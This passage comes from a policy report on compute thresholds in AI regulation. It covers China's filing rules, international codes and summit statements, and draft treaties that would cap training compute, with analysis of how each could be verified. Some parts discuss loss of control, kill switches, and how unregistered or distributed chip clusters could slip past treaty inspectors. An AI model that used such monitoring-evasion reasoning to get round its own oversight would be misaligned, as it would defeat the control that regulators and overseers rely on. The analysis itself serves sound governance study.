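The boundary between registration and filing is unclear for companies that alter a model. Writing prompts, connecting a store of documents or changing the output format doesn't usually require a new filing. Fine-tuning may, but Mondaq's guide identifies no published rule on how much fine-tuning requires one. It suggests looking at whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed substantially and whether the company now controls it independently. South Korea's guidelines do give a figure for retraining, a third of the parameters, although retraining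 that many could still take little compute.

Enforcement became more visible in April 2026, when the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI apps and made failure to file or register one of its first priorities. By July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That total covers every kind of violation in the campaign, so it doesn't show how many providers had failed to file.

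### How many services are on the register?

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions.

| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | Mondaq |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

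The year-end totals are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the August totals are from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). There were 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, from 330 in 2025 to 520 in those ten months, as more businesses added AI features to existing products.

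These figures count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services. Even so, the figures are far higher than the number of models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI's detailed list from 2025 had only 33 models worldwide above 10^25 FLOP.

### What this trigger catches and misses

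A rule based on public services covers many products that a compute threshold would miss. The distilled model that apparently fell outside New York's law in 2026 would need a filing in China before the public could use it, however little compute its training took. So would models small enough to run on a phone, three of which completed filings in September and October 2026. This coverage makes sense for preventing fraud and defamation, or for censorship, because the harm depends on what users see.

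The Interim Measures exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or apply generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and used it only to write its own software would not have to file anything under the measures. New York's law would cover the same developer from the start of the training run.

The CAC learns late about even those models meant for the public, because providers apply when they want to launch a service, usually after the expensive part of training is over. The authorities can then hold back the service, but the model already exists and its weights may be at risk of theft.

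The national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface. On a natural reading, this excludes a laboratory that only publishes an open model's weights for download. A company that hosted those weights for Chinese users would have to file, but one that served only foreign users would not.

Other Chinese rules cover some of this activity. Data protection law applies to internal systems that process personal information. Draft measures on ethics reviews would cover AI research in China that may endanger health, human dignity, the environment or public order, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. A blog, b2fxxx (2026), has a machine translation of ethics measures dated 2 April 2026, but their legal status is unconfirmed. An ethics review could examine a dangerous project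 before release, which the filing system can't do. However, whether the draft covers a project depends on the kind of risk it poses, so someone would have to recognize the danger first.

The CAC could close a small part of the gap by asking for training compute on the filing form. Applicants already describe their models and training data, so this would add little work. The answers would give the authorities a list of the largest models behind public services, but not internal models. To find those, China would need a duty that applies when a developer trains a model, whether or not the model is offered to the public.

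### Why the rules took this form

The legal texts clearly link filing to content control. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilization appears in the 2018 assessment rules, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2023 rules on deep synthesis and the Interim Measures. The Interim Measures also require providers to respect socialist core values and prevent prohibited content. Training compute has little bearing on preventing such content, because a small model can produce it as easily as a large one.

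The decision to supervise services is also documented. The regulators' April 2023 draft covered both the research and development of generative AI products for the public and their use. The final version removed the reference to research and development and added the express exclusion for work not offered to the public. So the regulators considered covering laboratories and chose not to, but this doesn't show that they considered and rejected a compute threshold.

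They also had no obvious foreign threshold to copy, because the American and EU figures both appeared months after the Interim Measures, in late 2023. Both figures were well known by the time of the national standard of April 2025, but its drafters were setting tests for an existing filing system and had little reason to change which services that system covered.

Chip shortages are a more speculative explanation. American export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Chinese government may have seen no use for a threshold its own developers could hardly reach, or may not have wanted to burden the few that came close. No known official source gives either reason.

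The figures only partly support the inference. Going by Epoch's 2025 list, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered no Chinese model, but one of 10^25 would have covered several. China's AI computing capacity also grew 177 percent in a year, to 2,185 × 10^18 FLOP/s in June 2026, according to China Review News Agency's *中國生成式人工智能用戶規模突破7億人* (2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, a developer with 1 percent of that capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about 132 days. The same report describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips already in operation. If chip limits ever were a reason not to set a threshold, they are becoming a weaker one.

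### The scholars' draft that mentioned compute

In March 2024, seven Chinese experts circulated a complete draft AI law as a suggestion to legislators, not a government bill. Six were law professors, and the seventh was an engineer from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked research institute. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed special duties for "critical AI".

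Under Article 50 of the draft, AI counts as critical if it is part of critical infrastructure, may significantly affect people's life, freedom or dignity, is named as critical by another law, or is a large foundation model. The draft would identify these models by their "compute, parameters, and scale of use", but it sets no level for any of the three.

It also leaves unclear whether a model must reach all three levels, though the word "and" suggests that it must. In that case a model could not qualify under this category until it had been released and had users, however much compute its training had used. If the authorities instead weighed the three factors together, they could designate a very large model earlier.

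The government would decide which AI was critical and announce the results, and a provider would have seven working days after receiving notice to register. This differs from South Korea and New York, where developers make the first judgement. China's approach would give companies more certainty, but officials would need to know about a model before they could designate it.

Developers and providers of critical AI would have to:

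- set up a specialized security body and name a person responsible for it
- assess security risks at least once a year and report the results
- disclose risks to users
- prepare an emergency plan and report incidents promptly
- tell the authorities about mergers, divisions and closures.

The authorities would also inspect critical AI at random and hold regular emergency drills with its providers. If a critical system caused damage, the provider would be liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault. The maximum fine for serious violations of the law would be 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, compared with $20,300 in South Korea.

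Article 77 separately covers developers of general-purpose AI, which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields. These developers would have to use "value alignment" and other methods to make the AI safe, assess it regularly and report the results. The duties have no compute threshold, so they could apply to a capable model trained with little compute.

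But Article 95 of the draft exempts scientific research and all free, open-source AI, which would have left two of the filing system's main gaps open. A laboratory could argue that a huge experimental model was research, and a developer that released its model free and open-source would have no duties even if millions of people used it. The exemption favours Chinese developers that release open models, but the draft gives no reason for it.

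Another group of scholars has worked on a separate model law since 2023. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, described its first version as an early step in a long process. The later *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* combines a register with licences for activities on a "negative list". Such a list could include training above a certain amount of compute, but whether this one does is unconfirmed.

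### The official framework and the planned AI law

China's closest official equivalent to a graded system for all AI is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a non-binding document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. TC260 released a second version in September 2025. Version 2.0 grades risks from low to extremely serious by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

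Compute is not one of those three criteria, but it could serve as rough evidence of a model's "level of intelligence", especially before anyone can test the finished model. TC260 has been working on a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications, and it could include a compute threshold there. But the standard's title refers to applications, which suggests that it will again focus mainly on how people use a system.

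The framework now describes risks well beyond online content. Version 2.0 covers AI self-awareness and the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and its technical measures include kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Both can arise without a public service in China, so they are harder to manage through the filing system than prohibited content is. Chinese regulators therefore have more reason to consider a training-stage rule than they did in 2023.

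A general AI law would be the obvious place for a compute threshold. Several deputies to the National People's Congress proposed drafting such a law at its 2025 session, according to Geopolitechs (2025). In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster progress on the law, according to the monthly AI newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree. It is unconfirmed whether an official draft has appeared, or whether any Chinese rule on frontier risks from 2026 uses compute as a criterion.

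## What do international codes and conventions use to define advanced AI?

International codes and conventions define advanced AI with phrases such as "the most advanced AI systems", and none is known to contain a compute threshold. The main texts are the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (2023), the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit (2024) and the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024). Two more statements followed in autumn 2026, and on 30 November the British prime minister proposed a "Manchester Compact". The convention is the only treaty among the finished texts.

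| Text | What it covers | Binding? | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | "The most advanced AI systems" | No | None |
| OECD reporting framework for the code, February 2025 | Organizations that develop advanced AI systems | No | None |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models | No | None |
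| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | AI of any size that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | "Frontier AI models" | No | None |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | "The most powerful models", in a press account | A pledge | None known |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Undecided | None so far |

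### The Hiroshima code

The G7 code dates from 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The full text, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers voluntary guidance to developers of the "most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". It doesn't define "advanced" further, and the list begins with "including", so other kinds of system could also qualify.

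The code lists 11 actions for developers, none of which depends on how much compute went into training. They include testing systems before release, publishing transparency reports on "all new significant releases", sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights. The risks developers should look for include help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

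Developers should follow the code's actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", so a company with a fairly harmless model can endorse the code and do little. The exact definition of advanced AI therefore matters less than it would in a statute, where all the duties can begin at a single threshold. But this also means each company judges whether its system is advanced and how much care it needs.

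The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring what companies did. As a result, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework in February 2025, a questionnaire in which developers describe how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them.

### What "threshold" means in the Seoul commitments

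The thresholds in the Seoul commitments are levels of severe risk, not amounts of compute. Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) grew in February 2025.

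In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated and the steps it would take to stay below them. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below a threshold, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The commitments let companies base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors.

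The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of the three kinds of risk it tracks. The table paraphrases the thresholds for two of these kinds of risk.

| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help |
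| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model can fully automate AI research, shown for example by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Only the "fifth of the time" figure in the table resembles a statutory threshold, and it measures the speed of research.

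Suppose OpenAI trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and finds that it gives novices real help with a known biological weapon. The framework would classify that model as High, even though it falls below New York's compute threshold. Suppose a second model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, gives no such help. New York's act would cover it, but the framework would require no special biological safeguards for it.

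Compute can still determine when a company runs its tests. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for more efficient training methods) of the last model assessed. Because this threshold was relative to Anthropic's own earlier model, it could not serve as a common threshold for the industry.

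The company sets these thresholds and can change them, which is an obvious weakness. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions make abuse less likely, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

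At the same summit, 27 nations agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to work on shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities "could pose 'severe risks'" without mitigation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The leaders of ten countries and the EU had agreed the separate Seoul Declaration a day earlier (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). No agreed set of shared thresholds is known to have followed the Ministerial Statement.

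### A convention about rights

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Its entry into force is unconfirmed.

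The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has no category for advanced AI. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It covers activities in a system's lifecycle that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A small program that helps a city decide who receives housing benefit would be covered, even if its training took less than a billionth of 10^26 operations.

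A much larger model could fall outside the convention, which exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to companies that aren't acting on behalf of a public authority or to address the risks by other means.

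A compute threshold would do little to serve the convention's purpose, as with Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk uses. But the convention lets states make their measures stricter as the severity and probability of harm increase, so a state could add a compute threshold to its own implementing law.

### The statements of autumn 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It calls on companies to accept evaluation by independent experts and mandatory testing before deployment. It also calls on UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models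 by Finland*, 2026).

The call is not binding and sets none of those capability thresholds. At its launch, 22 leaders had endorsed it, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, endorsed it. The Commission administers the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so supporting international capability thresholds evidently doesn't require giving up a compute threshold at home.

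Only testing can confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold, so an institution that wanted to convene states before a model is tested would also need a warning sign such as planned compute.

The UN's own work has produced evidence and discussion rather than rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military uses. The resolution contains no compute figure, and the panel has no regulatory power. The panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call. Whether the brief discusses compute thresholds is unconfirmed.

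*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. It is unconfirmed whether their declaration includes a way to identify those models.

### Why these texts use words

None of these texts is known to explain why it lacks a compute threshold, so the reasons must be inferred. The best-supported one is that the states involved had different laws. The G7 had no common figure to adopt when it published the Hiroshima code. President Biden signed his executive order, with its 10^26 threshold, the same day, and EU negotiators did not settle on 10^25 until December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the code as building on and closely aligned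 with existing policies across the G7. The code allows jurisdictions to implement its actions in their own ways.

The G7 members would find it no easier to agree on a common threshold today. France, Germany and Italy are subject to the EU's threshold, while the other four have no national threshold. All seven governments can support a text that uses the term "most advanced" without changing their domestic rules.

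The definitions are probably also loose because participation is voluntary. As with Britain's voluntary testing, the boundary doesn't have to be exact, and a loose one brings in more participants. The private treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed support this explanation. Most of them would restrict training, so developers would need to know in advance which runs are covered, and most use compute thresholds. Many of the official initiatives rely instead on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

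No international body can measure compute. The nearest thing is a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, which completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance covers how to evaluate what AI systems do. But the lack of such a body is a less convincing explanation for why the texts contain no number, because New York and the EU also rely mainly on developers to count their own operations. A voluntary code could ask companies to do the same, and the OECD could add a line for training compute to its questionnaire.

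### Each company decides whether it is covered

The OECD published the first reports, from about 20 organizations, in April 2025. The organizations included well-known developers of advanced AI, such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Japanese telecoms companies such as NTT and KDDI, the software company Salesforce, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

Preferred Networks also reported, although its group's PLaMo-100B model is well below both the EU's and New York's thresholds. The company is a serious AI developer by Japanese standards, so its participation is reasonable under the code's wording. A school is harder to count among organizations developing "the most advanced AI systems", but the wording doesn't exclude it.

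xAI was missing from that first group, although it had released Grok-3 two months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok-3 took nearly 400 times as much compute as PLaMo-100B. So the reporting reached a school but not the developer of what was then the largest known model.

The extra participants do little harm, and their reports may be useful to smaller companies with similar systems. xAI's absence is the more serious problem. A compute threshold would not have solved it, because xAI could have ignored a voluntary code either way, but it would have made the absence easier to see. Outsiders could have compared the list of reports with public estimates of training compute and asked why a company above the threshold had not reported. Under the wording "most advanced", a company can say that it doesn't consider itself covered.

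The Seoul definition is a little tighter because it compares a model with the most advanced ones available. But it doesn't specify which tests to use, or on how many of them a model must match those models. A company whose model leads in programming but trails in biology could argue that the definition covers its model or that it doesn't.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated the day before. In it, the institute concluded that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this conclusion highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham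 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
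- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement doesn't mention compute or say which systems the guardrails would cover. This omission matters least for the first guardrail, which is a sensible aim for any AI system, and more for incident reports and independent checks, because it must be clear which developers have to submit to them.

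The AI Security Institute could provide an answer when it publishes details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. In October, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described similar work on standards for "the most capable AI systems". The institute said it wanted to help establish best practice that might later inform formal standards, not to mandate requirements. Judging from the October post, the new standards will probably be voluntary at first and may well keep defining these systems in words rather than by a numerical threshold.

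According to the same post, risks are now emerging earlier, during development, which is a good argument for adding a compute threshold. The standards could use planned compute to decide when security controls should begin, and test results to decide what the finished model needs. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, a threshold that counts only the final training run would miss a growing share of the relevant computation.

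The compact's prospects are uncertain. The leaders' summit will be in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), and Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait that long to act. According to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Politico report, few people know what form the compact will take, the US administration resists international regulation, and Britain was expected to hold private talks first and avoid any major move in Miami. Britain has also said it will work with India on technical standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

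### The US-China dialogue

An agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries that produce most of the largest known models. Burnham said in November that bringing the two together on supervising AI "feels challenging", though he thought governments had to aim for it (Hornung, *Burnham*).

Separately, on 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed.

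Neither government is known to have mentioned compute as a subject of the talks. An incident channel doesn't need a compute threshold. The two governments would need a way to identify large training runs if they negotiated limits on them, but neither has announced that aim.

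## What compute limits do draft treaties propose, and could they be verified?

Draft treaties on advanced AI would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. All are private proposals, and no government has adopted any. Inspectors could probably enforce such a limit today in data centres they know about. Hidden hardware is a harder problem, because a cluster of 5,000 advanced chips might escape detection and could exceed the lowest limit in about six days.

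### The proposed limits

Most of the drafts come from researchers and campaigners who fear that people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every kind of thinking. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short treaty text with one compute threshold for regulation and another for a ban. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti later wrote with three co-authors, proposes a much higher threshold for the ban.

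The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for each country that hosts AI systems to impose caps, backed by an international agreement. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with no fixed ban.

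| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lower limit and what it triggers | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP: regulation | None, but states report large concentrations of hardware |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | Clusters above 16 H100 chips must be in monitored facilities |
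| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | None listed | None listed |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s: reporting | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | None | Safety institutes would set it: audits | None |

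Koopmanschap and Barten describe two of the proposals as stricter than they are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives 10^25 FLOP, a figure taken from other regulatory proposals, only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that triggers "higher scrutiny". It mainly discusses how governments could stop training runs above whatever limit they chose. Koopmanschap and Barten also call Aguirre's lower limit a licensing threshold, but Aguirre attaches a reporting duty to it and bases his licence tiers on capability.

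Some proposals would let a shared international laboratory use more training compute than anyone else. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and even that laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers and gives no rule for converting from other formats, although developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit ones, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't reduce its total by switching formats. Aguirre's 10^27 limit covers all the compute behind a model's output, including the compute used to run it. His speed limit, equal to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, is meant to stop an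 AI system from operating too fast for people to supervise.

### Why the bans differ a thousandfold

Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than anyone had used to train a model by March 2025. He intends the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relies on strict liability, safety regulation and licences for everything below it. He concedes that a compute cap would probably not prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) from causing serious disruption unless the cap was quite low.

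Scher and colleagues want to stop scaling well before models become dangerous, though nobody knows at what scale that would happen. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a buffer in case those algorithms improved.

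By one estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The gap between the two bans therefore equals about six years of algorithmic progress, if progress continues at that rate.

Training runs can also quickly outgrow a cap set just above the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about half the compute allowed under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, a developer would have reached the cap about five months later. No run of that size is publicly known, but the cap may already be below the frontier. Aguirre called the figure adjustable.

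### What happens to models already above the ban

Miotti's draft treaty prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP, and its general obligations exempt no existing model. GPT-4 was already at about twenty times the limit when he published the text, so the treaty, read literally, would have required OpenAI to switch it off.

The MIRI agreement has the same limit but lets people keep using older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments could not realistically recall them. Governments could stop companies from improving them much, so the agreement limits further training of an older model, which it calls post-training, to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues compare their limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval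 powers to scrap dozens of warships they already had.

The ban would affect developers far from the frontier. Japan's PLaMo-100B, for example, would be slightly over the limit. Its developer could keep offering the model but could not train another like it.

Articles II and IV also leave open whether successive rounds of post-training count together. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total nine times the limit, though no single round would exceed it. Each round would need approval, which inspectors could refuse, but a cumulative limit would be safer.

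Leaving old models in use makes sense only if they are safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through their work for users. If a model could do that, the agreement would have to control what people asked it to do, which is more intrusive and harder to verify than controlling training. Scher and colleagues' judgement is now more than a year old, and they also warned that delay would make monitoring harder.

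### How the MIRI agreement would work

Like Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, the MIRI agreement bans superintelligence, but it also sets numerical limits on training compute. Suppose a university in a member country has 64 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and wants to train a language model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take about 23 days. It would be well below the level at which training is banned, but above the level at which it needs approval.

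**Registering the chips.** The university's government would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. It would give the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement, a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. The university would still own its chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Any transfer would need 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

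The agency tracks each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Factories that it can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Under the agreement, chip sales between members are approved by default, and sales to anyone else are refused by default.

Before training starts, the government reports the planned run, including all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency can examine the data under supervision but may not copy it without authorization. It also approves in advance a set of small changes the university may make during training.

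Inspectors representing the United States and China must both be at the facility and approve the training run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, so a university that invented a better training method could not use it until the agency added it to the list. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour look worrying.

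Monitoring of the chips continues even when no declared run is in progress. Inspectors may use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat parts of a declared job to see whether the results match. They can also limit the connections between chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one to answer questions. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

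The agency proposes new limits, and the United States and China, as the first members of an Executive Council, can each veto them. In an emergency, the director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The agency can also allow specialized projects, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Miotti's treaty, whose member states meet in Geneva at least once a year, is slower to adjust.

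Other articles restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered sites. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a state must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and that the other members can use that time to try to ensure that the state doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

### What someone could do with 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set the cluster limit at 16 H100s to leave hobbyists alone while making it impractical to train a large model on unregistered hardware. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. Each can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40 percent of peak speed, 16 chips perform about 6 × 10^15 operations per second. Scher and colleagues estimate that an unregistered cluster could do more than this, because they assume 50 percent of peak speed and 8-bit numbers,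 which an H100 processes twice as fast.

| Limit in the MIRI agreement | Time at 40%, 16-bit numbers | Time at 50%, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval) | About 18 days | About 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | About 6 months | About 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (general ban) | About 5 years | About 2 years |

The paper acknowledges that someone could exceed the approval limit using unregistered chips. It considers breaking the general ban this way impractical, which is reasonable, since a model that took five years to train would be badly outdated by the time it was finished. But the paper doesn't make the same calculation for the post-training ban, which could be broken in ten weeks to six months. A patient group that wanted to make an old open model more dangerous could easily manage that.

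Several groups could also combine their chips. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if the connections between them were fast enough. The agreement forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. Slow connections make such training difficult today, but if researchers solved that problem, inspectors would have little chance of noticing a hundred rooms with two servers each.

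### A treaty in which audits decide

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, exceeding the compute threshold would lead to an audit, and only a bad result would lead to a pause. An international network of AI safety institutes would set the threshold and decide how to count compute, and it could add other criteria. The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and they think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

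A developer above the threshold would face audits of its model, its security and its risk management. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its internal workings. Accredited private auditors could carry out the other two audits. If the institutes were not convinced the risk was acceptable, member states would have to ensure that development stopped. Unlike Bilge's treaty, this one does not exempt an international laboratory.

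The MIRI agreement would forbid a developer from starting to train a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The conditional treaty would let the developer train it as long as the institutes remained satisfied. That approach gives up much less if the model turns out to be harmless, and governments might find it easier to accept. Like South Korea's law, the conditional treaty uses compute only as a first filter.

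The conditional treaty depends on tests that aren't yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes in wording can alter a model's results. They also report that Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects tests as the main trigger for a pause because they can't detect dangers that nobody has thought of. The treaty partly allows for this by counting the institutes' doubts against the developer. But if the institutes applied that rule strictly, they might never approve anything, and the treaty would become a ban above whatever threshold they had chosen.

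### What inspectors could check today

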